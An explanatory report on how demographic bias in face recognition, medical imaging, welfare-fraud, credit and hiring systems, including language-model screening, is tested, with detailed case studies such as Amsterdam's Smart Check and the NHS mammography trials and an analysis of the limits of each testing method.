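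The Corsight test also shows that one system's pattern of missed matches may not apply to another. Corsight recognised Black men most often, at 94%, and White men least often, at 86%. Cognitec, at a threshold of 0.9, correctly matched Black men least often, at 83%. The laboratory found that the differences between Corsight's groups were not significant. They may also partly come from the setting, because more Black volunteers attended on the day in Piccadilly Circus when the software recognised the most people.

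### Whether the replacement has "no statistically significant bias"

The Home Office has bought Idemia's software to replace Cognitec's. A spokesperson described it as a new algorithm "which has no statistically significant bias", according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The minister Hanson (2025), in *Biometrics*, made the narrower claim to Parliament that the system "can be used with" no statistically significant bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test uses similar wording and adds that the police have yet to choose the settings.

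The test supports the narrower version. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that every score for two pictures of the same person was 3,981 or higher, and no score for pictures of two different people was above 3,051. A threshold between those scores, such as 3,500, therefore separated the volunteers from strangers without error in any group, whereas no threshold did so for Cognitec.

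Outside that range, the laboratory found statistically significant differences between groups. At a threshold of 7,727, stricter than necessary for these pictures, Idemia's software found the right person in 97.4% of searches for Asian people and 92.5% for Black people. The rate was 90.2% for Black women and 95.3% for Black men. At a much looser threshold of 2,010, false positive rates differed significantly by age. They were also higher for Black women (9.1%) than for White women (3.2%), but the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant.

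The software therefore has statistically significant bias at some settings, and the spokesperson's statement was wrong. In March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary whether the police would have to use the settings at which the test found no such bias, or could choose others.

The laboratory's safe range might also shrink in real use, because a larger gallery would raise the best score that a stranger achieves. In the test, raising the threshold by about 480 points cut false positives to roughly a tenth. If that pattern continued, a gallery 100 times larger would need a threshold about 960 points higher to keep the same false positive rate. A threshold close to 3,981 would probably still cause few false positives in a gallery that large, so gallery size alone might not be a problem for good pictures.

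Poor pictures are a greater concern, because they lower the scores for two pictures of the same person. If a blurred picture of a Black woman scores 3,200 against her own custody photograph, the system will miss her at a threshold of 3,500. The police would then have a reason to lower the threshold, and differences in false positives could return. The test cannot show how likely this is, because all the pictures were good.

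Idemia's results are nevertheless much better than Cognitec's on the same material. When its overall false positive rate was 2.0%, Idemia's software had a rate of 1.5% for White people and 2.4% for both Asian and Black people. At a threshold of 0.8, Cognitec's software had a similar overall rate of 2.7%, but its rates for the three groups ranged from 0.04% to 5.5%. Replacing Cognitec's software with Idemia's should reduce the difference between ethnic groups even if the police choose an imperfect threshold.

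### Results across many vendors

NIST's 2019 study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and showed how much such differences vary between products. In one-to-one comparisons, which check whether two photographs show the same person, many algorithms produced false positives 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others. False-positive rates were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women usually had higher rates than men. False negatives differed much less, often by less than a factor of three.

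Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the mix of people in the training data matters, but NIST could not check because it did not see how developers had trained their software. In searches of an American mugshot gallery, Black women had the highest false positive rates, as they later did in the British Cognitec test. But a few of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups in these searches. A buyer therefore cannot predict one product's bias from the industry average.

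NIST now updates its results as developers submit new software. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that demographic differences remained in the September 2026 results for one-to-one comparison, although the most accurate algorithms had changed.

NIST also tests software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* that the ranking of these algorithms changes with the demographic group, the image resolution and the age limit. A website checking that users are adults and an app checking for children under 13 might therefore need different products.

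In the US General Services Administration's study of remote identity checks (Fatima and colleagues), participants took the pictures with their own phones, so the results reflect differences between cameras and poor lighting at home. Two of the five products met the study's criterion for treating all groups equitably, which allowed wide margins for chance. A third rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often, and a fourth performed better for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants than for the rest. Agencies choosing between these products would have faced very different risks of turning away eligible people.

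Australia's 2025 age assurance trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 providers. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body, ran it for the Australian government, which was preparing to ban under-16s from social media. Some of the technologies estimated age from a face, while others checked documents or other records. The trial included tests with school students, who matter most for an age limit of 16.

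The trial found that the technologies performed broadly consistently across demographic groups, including for Indigenous Australians, although developers had little training data from Indigenous people. It also found that face-based estimates were less accurate for some groups, including non-White users. A general finding of consistency is of limited use to a platform choosing one product, because the platform needs that product's error rates for 15- and 16-year-olds in each group. Small errors in estimated age matter most near the age limit.

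### What ISO/IEC 19795-10 adds

The tests described here define groups and summarise differences in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. The National Physical Laboratory follows two parts of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1 and 19795-2, which cover how to run and report biometric tests in general. Another part, ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, covers how to define demographic groups, assign people to them, and measure and report variation in their error rates. None of the laboratory's four reports lists that part among the standards followed.

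A common method lets testers compare products even when their overall error rates differ. For example, Grother at NIST has proposed dividing the highest group error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For three groups, the geometric mean is the cube root of the three rates multiplied together. A result of 1 means all the groups have the same rate.

For Cognitec at a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rates for White, Asian and Black people were 0.04%, 4.0% and 5.5%. Their geometric mean is 0.96%, so the measure is 5.5 / 0.96, or about 5.7. For Idemia at a threshold of 2,010, the rates were 3.5%, 6.3% and 6.6%, and the measure is about 1.3. Idemia had more false positives overall at that threshold, but its rates differed much less between groups.

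The measure fails when any group has a rate of zero, because the geometric mean is then also zero. This happened with White men in the Cognitec test at 0.8. The measure is also unstable when a rate depends on one or two errors. If the White rate had been 0.08% instead of 0.04%, Cognitec's result would have fallen from 5.7 to about 4.6. The standard also sets no maximum acceptable difference, so a company that follows it has reported its bias in a recognised way but has not passed a test of fairness.

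## When a test result does not hold where the system is used

When a hospital or benefits office starts using a system, conditions often differ from those in the test, and a gap between groups can then grow, shrink or reverse. This has five common causes, which a tester can often tell apart.

### Why a gap changes in real use

The people a system is used on may differ from those in the test. Suppose a system misses 5% of tumours in patients under 60 and 15% in older patients, whatever their ethnicity. In the test, half the tumour patients in each ethnic group were over 60, so the system missed 10% in both. At a hospital where 30% of group A's tumour patients and 80% of group B's are over 60, it would miss 8% in group A and 13% in group B. A tester who compared the ethnic groups within each age band would find no gap, which would show that the overall gap came from the difference in age.

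In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) used statistical tests to identify which relationships in the data had changed, for example whether images from patients of the same age and with the same diagnosis were still similar. In two medical applications, the changes were more complex than researchers often assume, so a remedy aimed at a single cause may fail.

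Equipment and records also vary. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 breast X-ray systems in the UK and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses. The audit did not run any AI on the images, but *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) compared devices at several sites and found considerable differences in AI performance. As with slide scanners in clinical archives, a difference between machines can look like a difference between groups of patients. If machines are the cause, errors would cluster at certain sites, and the gap between groups would shrink when the tester compared patients scanned on the same type of machine. For systems that read forms or case files, it is useful to compare how often each field is empty in the test data and in live records.

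A different threshold can change a system's errors even if the system ranks cases as well as before. The first sign of this is that the system flags a larger or smaller share of people than it did in the test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services in the National Health Service (NHS) and found no systematic differences between demographic groups. When the researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the scores had shifted and the threshold needed resetting. To recount each group's errors at the new threshold, a tester needs the scores from the original test, not just the yes-or-no results.

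Performance can also change over time as suppliers update their software and different people apply for a service. The tester would see error rates drift from month to month. As in a remote test, the tester can rerun stored cases to check whether the system itself has changed. If its answers are the same as before, the cause lies in the people applying, the equipment or the records.

Staff may follow the system's output for one group and override it for another. The economist Alex Albright found in 2019 that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a lenient default for Black defendants than for similar White defendants with the same moderate risk score. The system's outputs would then match the test results, but the final decisions would not. To detect this, the organisation has to record both the output and the decision for each person, then compare override rates between groups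 among people with similar scores.

Even live data may not show how many cases a system missed, because staff usually investigate only the people it flags. The most direct way to find out is to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases, without penalising the people in it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare-fraud model for bias, corrected it and tested it again, but the bias reversed in real use. The model, Smart Check, scored each welfare application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left sex, nationality and age out of the features.

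Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model through a public records request. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run, and the city returned only totals for each group. This arrangement required some trust. The city also could not recreate its original split between training and test data, a problem that archiving the exact test cases would have avoided.

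The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city wanted to spread needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. By this measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's caseworkers had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

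Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

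The city reduced the bias by reweighting its training data. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality, and less to people with a non-Western one, among past cases that had merited investigation. It did the reverse among cases that had not. The new model wrongly flagged the two groups almost equally often, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry now lists the model as out of use but still includes that statement.

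The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a live pilot in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, although the city had designed it to send fewer, and it was no better at choosing whom to investigate. Reweighting by nationality had also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked.

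More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of live applicants. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the model's threshold was therefore too low for live applicants, so the model flagged too many of them. A higher threshold would have reduced needless investigations, but nobody has shown that it would have removed the new bias.

The city's chosen measure, the share of a whole group that a model wrongly flags, was also sensitive to the mix of applicants. It equals the model's false positive rate for the group multiplied by the share of the group that does not merit investigation. In the figures above, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation. If that share had been 90% for both groups, the original model would have wrongly flagged 23% of Dutch and 39% of non-Dutch applicants at the same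 false positive rates, a relative difference of 70% instead of 30%. But such a change would have brought back the bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the pilot found the opposite, so something else must also have changed.

Staff judgement may partly explain the different results. An employee decided whether each flag was right, and the city admitted that such labels were open to interpretation. If employees judged cases differently in the pilot than in the earlier test, the measured bias could change even if the model stayed the same. A second reviewer could have tested this by regrading a sample without seeing the applicants' sex or nationality.

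Chance may have contributed too. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a difference of 22% or more between the sexes would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The pilot was therefore too small to settle whether the model was biased against women, and it was far from showing that the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating".

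De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

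Accounts differ on whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process. A city that runs a similar pilot should have caseworkers and the model assess the same current applications independently, and use the results to set the threshold before any output affects an applicant.

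### Whether fairness at one hospital carries over to another

The largest body of evidence on this question comes from medical imaging, because several hospitals have released X-rays with patients' age, sex and sometimes race. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. Many of the models used techniques meant to reduce gaps between groups, and on the Boston data some of these techniques narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. The researchers then tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

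Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnostic task and patient characteristic studied, the models with the smallest gaps between patient groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston went with smaller gaps elsewhere, but only weakly. But for gaps between age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs, the Boston results predicted the results elsewhere almost perfectly.

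In one of the researchers' examples, a model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays had almost the same false positive rate for women and men there. A false positive here means declaring a sick patient healthy. A tester who saw only the Stanford result would have passed the model. On the Boston X-rays, its false positive rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

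Yang and colleagues found that choosing models whose internal features revealed less about a patient's age, sex or race tended to give smaller gaps at outside hospitals than choosing models with small gaps at the original hospitals. But *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) found no such pattern within another model, where the early layers contained the least information about race but produced the largest gaps. Inspecting a model's internal features therefore cannot replace testing it on the patients it will serve.

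The newest large comparison suggests that many racial gaps come from using one threshold for everyone. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from the same two American hospitals. They measured how well each model ranked images, meaning whether it gave higher scores to X-rays with a disease than to those without, and separately measured its errors at a shared threshold. Within each hospital, no model ranked images significantly better for one race than for another. But at the shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly by race for 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The group with the highest rate typically had 12 more false positives per 100 healthy X-rays than the group with the lowest in Boston, and 6 more at Stanford.

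In these models, the group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed disease, because its scores were lower overall. The researchers advise developers and hospitals to examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test whether separate thresholds would work. Separate thresholds could also raise the legal problem of treating people differently by race. The finding about ranking is also limited, because the Boston test could typically detect a racial difference only if it was at least about 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

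When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all the patients, the typical gap in false alarms was 21 per 100, larger than at either hospital. All the Hispanic patients came from Boston and 77% of the Asian patients from Stanford, so differences between the hospitals looked like differences between races. Anyone who combines hospitals in one test set should report each group's results within each hospital as well as overall.

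Age, sex and race may also be too coarse to show where a model fails. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used algorithms to sort chest X-rays into groups of similar images, and found larger performance gaps between these groups than between demographic ones. The law does not protect such a group in itself, but a hospital could check whether one ethnic group makes up an unusual share of it.

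### Independent clinical test sets

The most detailed independent results by ethnicity come from Britain. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested software that checks images for eye damage caused by diabetes. They invited 25 companies, and eight submitted software to a secure server. None of the eight had trained its software on the test images or saw the human graders' answers. The 1.2 million images came from about 200,000 consecutive screening visits in north-east London, where 32% of the people screened were White, 17% Black and 39% South Asian.

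They needed so many visits because the most serious form of the disease is rare. Even this collection contained only 1,978 cases of it across all ethnic groups. For moderate-to-severe and very severe disease, each product's detection rate usually varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups, but by up to 7 points with age. Human graders also did worse with older patients. Differences were larger among all patients who needed a referral, most of whom had milder damage.

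| System | Detected among people needing referral: White | Black | South Asian | False positives: White | Black | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelus | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

The graders' decisions served as the reference labels. Artelus and Retmarker flagged White people more readily than Black and South Asian people, so White people had more false positives but fewer missed cases. EyeArt and MONA showed the opposite pattern. A shared threshold would produce these differences if scores differed between groups, as in the chest X-ray models. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that performance was equitable across groups. That conclusion is reasonable for severe disease, but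 a screening service choosing between products should know that Retmarker missed about 20% of Black patients who needed a referral, compared with 12% of White patients.

VAI-B is a Swedish platform for testing breast-cancer software. It began with three commercial products and mammograms from three hospitals. Suppliers cannot see the test data, and hospitals cannot see the suppliers' software. A pilot used records of 8,080 women with breast cancer and 36,339 healthy women. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) has since used such data to study what happens when a threshold is set using data from women who differ from those a service screens. That design tests the problem the NHS sites had, and a tester with a large archive can repeat it for any group before a system goes live.

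The United States has the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center's withheld collection, but published evidence on American products is scattered. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (2026) reviewed studies of imaging software and found that several systems performed differently across racial and ethnic groups, particularly historically underrepresented ones. These studies used different patients and methods, so their results cannot be used to rank products against each other, as the London test's results can.

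### Central test sets or local checks

In a late 2023 article in the medical journal JAMA, Nigam Shah of Stanford and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" for health AI. The co-authors included officials from the FDA and the federal office for health information technology. The laboratories would test products using shared methods and publish reports on how well the products worked for different populations and at different sites. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, took up the idea.

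The arguments for central testing are scale and comparability. The London researchers could examine a rare disease in three ethnic groups because they had 200,000 visits, and they could compare eight products on the same patients. Few hospitals could do this. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a national survey in 2025 and found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and only 44% had checked for bias. Without shared laboratories, patients at poorer hospitals may get the least-tested systems.

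Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that hospitals should instead validate each model on their own patients before use and regularly afterwards. They reasoned that success at one hospital does not show that a model will work at another, or that it will keep working. The later results from Yang and colleagues strengthen this case, since a central laboratory could have certified a model that was fair for its own patients but not for the next hospital's. Shah and Michael Pencina of Duke University signed both proposals, so the two are easier to combine than the debate sometimes suggests.

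Critics of the laboratories worried most about conflicts of interest. Some of the medical centres likely to run them also develop AI or work with companies that do, and large technology firms belong to the coalition. Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that established companies could end up judging their smaller competitors. Testing fees would also be harder for a start-up to afford than for a large company. Public funding, published results for every product and a ban on laboratories testing products they profit from would address much of this criticism, but these measures would cost money.

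Local checks involve conflicts of interest too, because a hospital that has bought a system has a reason to find that it works. They also cost money at every site. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that a hospital adopting a new system will usually lack expert labels for its own images, which are expensive to obtain. Without these labels, the hospital can compare how often the system flags images from each group but cannot tell which flags are wrong.

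Small samples are a harder problem, especially when testing for missed disease. The detection rates in the NHS mammography study imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, including those found during 39 months of follow-up. If a service screens 10,000 women a year and a tenth of them are from one ethnic group, it would see about 17 cancers a year in that group. Distinguishing a 40% miss rate from a 50% one takes about 385 cancers per group, or more than 20 years of screening at that service. Differences in false positive rates are easier to detect, since distinguishing 6% from 9% takes about 1,200 healthy women per group, and the service would screen that many from the ethnic group in about 15 months.

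The American laboratories lost political support in 2025, when the Trump administration distanced itself from the coalition. The coalition has since worked with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, on guidance for how hospitals use AI. As Yang and colleagues noted in 2024, the FDA does not require validation by outsiders, and the 2024 federal rule on discrimination by such tools does not tell hospitals how to test them.

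The NHS mammography study of 2026 used both past records and a trial at 12 sites, and the evidence best supports this combination. The records came from several services and included enough cancers to compare groups, while the trial revealed a threshold problem that the records had not. A hospital that cannot measure its own miss rates by ethnicity can use those from a central test, provided it checks that its equipment, its patients and the share of each group flagged are similar to those in the test.

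## Systems and groups that no independent test set covers

Governments have built test sets mainly for systems that take a standard input, such as a photograph of a face or an eye. *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Chinese state institute built one from 6,327 eye photographs. The US Education Department has tested software that marks pupils' answers, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023). The National Institute of Justice, a US research agency, has tested forecasts of reoffending.

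| Use | Government or conformity-body test set | Holder or organiser | Groups recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Yes | NIST (US); National Physical Laboratory (UK) | Age, sex and region of birth (US); age, sex and ethnicity (UK) |
| Age estimation | Yes | NIST; Age Check Certification Scheme, for an Australian trial | Age and ethnicity, including Indigenous Australians (Australia) |
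| Medical imaging | Yes, for some diseases | National Institutes for Food and Drug Control (China); NHS eye screening in London | Province of the hospital (China); age and ethnicity (London) |
| Hiring | None known | – | – |
| Credit | None known | – | – |
| Welfare | None known | – | – |
| Education | Yes, for marking answers in a US national test | US Education Department | Sex, race and ethnicity, disability, learning English |
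| Policing forecasts | Partly, for reoffending on parole in one US state | National Institute of Justice | Age, sex, Black or White |

New York City's mandatory hiring audits normally use employers' own records, and Amsterdam tested its welfare model on the city's own cases. An agency may still hold an unpublished test set for hiring, credit or welfare.

A "yes" in the table can cover very little of a field. The American education tests used answers from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of what pupils know. In the 2023 mathematics test, the winning software showed no substantial differences between groups. An earlier reading test began in September 2021 and required entrants to analyse bias, according to the National Assessment Governing Board (2023). It found significant bias for pupils learning English on some questions. Neither result applies to software that selects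 students for a course or monitors them during an exam.

The reoffending test covered 7,807 people on parole in Georgia, according to the National Institute of Justice's *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*. Entrants forecast the chance that each person would be arrested for a new offence within one, two or three years. A forecast of 50% or more counted as a false positive if no arrest followed, and the institute lowered a team's score if its false positive rates differed between Black and White people. One winning team avoided this penalty by keeping every forecast below 50%, as it explains in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*. Both groups had a false positive rate of zero, although the forecasts could still have been less accurate for one of them. The test also used arrests to measure reoffending, so it could not separate reoffending from police attention.

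### Why hiring, credit and welfare are hard to cover

Every face recognition product accepts a photograph, so one set of photographs can test them all. Hiring, credit and welfare systems use whatever information each organisation collects. Another city, for example, might not record all the features that Amsterdam's welfare model used. A tester would have to build a new test set for each organisation or fill the empty fields with guesses, and those guesses could create or hide a gap in results between groups.

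Missing outcome data is a bigger obstacle, because a lender can observe repayment only among the people it lends to. In this invented example, 750 of the 1,000 applicants in each group would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 750 | 500 |
| Approved and repaid | 675 | 450 |
| Repayment rate among those approved | 90% | 90% |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 75 | 300 |
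| Share of good borrowers rejected | 10% | 40% |

The lender can see only the first four rows. They show a lower approval rate for group B, but the equal repayment rates seem to support the explanation that group B contains more bad risks. If a tester builds a test set from the 1,250 loans with known outcomes, the lender's system will approve all of them again. It will appear to reject no good borrowers in either group, so the test will miss a gap of 30 percentage points between the groups.

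The tester can calculate how large the gap might be. If none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the system wrongly rejected nobody and there is no gap. If all of them would have repaid, it wrongly rejected 250 of 925 good borrowers in group A (27%) and 500 of 950 in group B (53%). The lender's records are consistent with both cases.

A lender could find out how many of the applicants it would normally reject would repay by approving a random sample of them. In the example, about 30% would repay in group A and 60% in group B. This costs the lender money, and an outside tester cannot do it without the lender's help. It is cheaper to use records from other lenders that approved some of these applicants, but those applicants may be more likely to repay than the rest. Employers face the same problem with applicants they never hired, and welfare offices with claims they never investigated.

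Experts may also disagree about the correct decision. In *AgentFairBench*, experts checked the labels for invented cases and agreed with 92% of them in lending, 88% in hiring and 67% in medical triage. A clinician rejected three triage labels because triage decides how soon to see patients, not whether to turn them away. If experts dispute 12% of hiring labels, a difference of a few points between groups may reflect the labels as much as the system.

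### Groups that tests usually leave out

Most independent tests report results by age, sex and a few large ethnic groups. They rarely give separate results for disabled people, religious minorities, people of mixed ethnicity, transgender people or speakers of minority languages. Some of these groups face severe discrimination. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of experiments with fictitious job applications, in which employers discriminated against disabled and older applicants at least as much as against ethnic minorities.

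One reason a test set may not cover a group is that it includes too few of its members, as with the volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity in the National Physical Laboratory's test. Testers can also leave out a small group to protect its members' privacy. The National Institute of Justice included only Black and White people in its data because there were so few others on parole in Georgia that someone might have identified them. A tester can reduce this risk by keeping the records secret and publishing only totals, but an open contest has to give the records to entrants.

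Disabled people are a large group with varied disabilities. A face recognition system might fail for a person whose face is partly paralysed but work normally for someone who uses a wheelchair. The American education tests grouped pupils by whether they had an individual education plan, which schools write for children with many different disabilities. An average across all these pupils could hide a failure that affects only those with dyslexia.

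Often nobody recorded the characteristic. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* used data from two British screening services, which had ethnicity data for fewer than 30% of the women, so the researchers could not compare ethnic groups. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* covered three British centres but used ethnicity data from only one, where staff collected it routinely. In the Chinese eye test, the hospitals had removed patients' identifying details, so Wang and colleagues used each hospital's location to describe where patients came from. None of the 11 hospitals was a primary hospital or community clinic, so the results may be a poor guide to performance for people who rely on local clinics.

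Rules about which cases to include can also remove people from a test set. The study of cancer risk prediction left out women with breast implants and women whose X-rays did not consist of the four standard views, because the software could not process their images. Such a rule might also exclude disabled women who cannot hold the standard positions. The software does not work for any of these women, but its error rate does not include them. A tester should report how many people in each group the software could not process.

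Data protection law adds to the difficulty in the EU, because the AI Act's exception for bias testing does not cover outside testers. Some people also prefer not to declare a characteristic that has exposed them to hostility. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 0.5% of people aged 16 and over reported a gender identity different from their sex registered at birth, and 6% did not answer. The statistics office later acknowledged that some people may have misunderstood the question.

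Such mistakes shrink the measured gap, as in the earlier example of misrecorded groups. If 0.5% of people are transgender and all of them say so, but 0.25% of everyone else ticks the same box by mistake, the measured gap would be about a third smaller than the real one. Recruiting volunteers through transgender organisations would give more reliable records, although the volunteers might not be typical.

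### Language models that screen or score people

An employer can give a language model a CV, an interview transcript or a manager's notes, and ask for a score, a shortlist or a summary. No fixed set of test cases can represent all these uses. The results also depend on the employer's instructions, and the supplier may replace the model during the contract.

Researchers therefore often use paired tests. Both versions of an application have the same qualifications, so these tests need no record of who would have done the job well. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) and work by Keita and colleagues used this method on a large scale.

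| Study | What changed | Scale | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Names associated with Black or White people | 14 models, 24,024 pairs each | Yes or no to a phone interview | One 2023 model favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points; nine later models favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points; four showed no significant gap |
| Keita and colleagues | Names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words | 5 models, 2,484 CVs in 12 versions | Estimated salary | Every model gave men's versions higher salaries, by 1.0% to 2.8% |
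| Vohra and Ravikiran | Names only | 5 models, 40,726 requests in hiring, lending and triage | Rating, yes or no, and ranking | No significant gap in 36 planned comparisons, after correction |

Gao and colleagues matched pairs of invented candidates, one with a White-associated name and one with a Black-associated name, to 6,007 real job advertisements. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It accepted only the candidate with the White-associated name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-associated name in 443, a difference equal to 2.1% of all pairs. The bias changed direction in the same company's 2024 model, GPT-4o-mini, which favoured Black-associated names by 0.6 percentage points. The company's 2026 model, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. A test result for one version may therefore not apply to the next, and even the group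 at a disadvantage may differ.

The direction of bias may also depend on which output is tested. In the same study, ten of the 12 later models with results by sex favoured women for interviews, while every model in the study by Keita and colleagues estimated higher salaries for men. The two studies used different models and CVs, so they do not prove that a single model does both. But an employer that tests only its shortlisting could miss a bias in the salaries it offers.

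Keita and colleagues also show how hard it is to change only one thing between two CVs. Their men's CVs contained words such as "decisive" and their women's CVs words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. To separate the effect of these words from that of the name, title and pronouns, the researchers gave both versions of 300 CVs the same descriptive words. The man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of the four models tested when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it played a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained about a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words explained the rest.

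A model may also fail to detect the cue. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's background from the full CV. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. A test may therefore find no bias against Native Americans because the model has not identified the applicants as Native American. The study used only "he" and "she", so it did not cover non-binary applicants.

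Different cues for the same group can produce different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts and found that both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), four models showed no significant preference between Anglo, Latino and Arabic names, but the prestige of an applicant's institution and the country both significantly affected the scores. Such a system could pass a test that changes only names and still disadvantage applicants from some countries.

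### China's question banks

China uses a different kind of test. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, covers services that generate text, images or other content for the public. It lists 31 risks that their output should avoid. Nine of these concern discrimination, with one each for ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, and one for any other kind.

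The standard's test method uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least once a month, with at least 50 questions for each type of discrimination. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and people or software check the answers. The service passes if at least 90% of the answers contain none of the 31 risks.

Because the pass mark covers all the risks together, a service can pass despite serious bias. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 about gender, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could give a discriminatory answer to all 25 and still score 97.5% if it had no other failures. The sample would include about 225 questions on discrimination of all types, and the model could fail 100 of these and still pass. A separate pass mark for each type would prevent this, but 25 questions are too few to measure a failure rate precisely.

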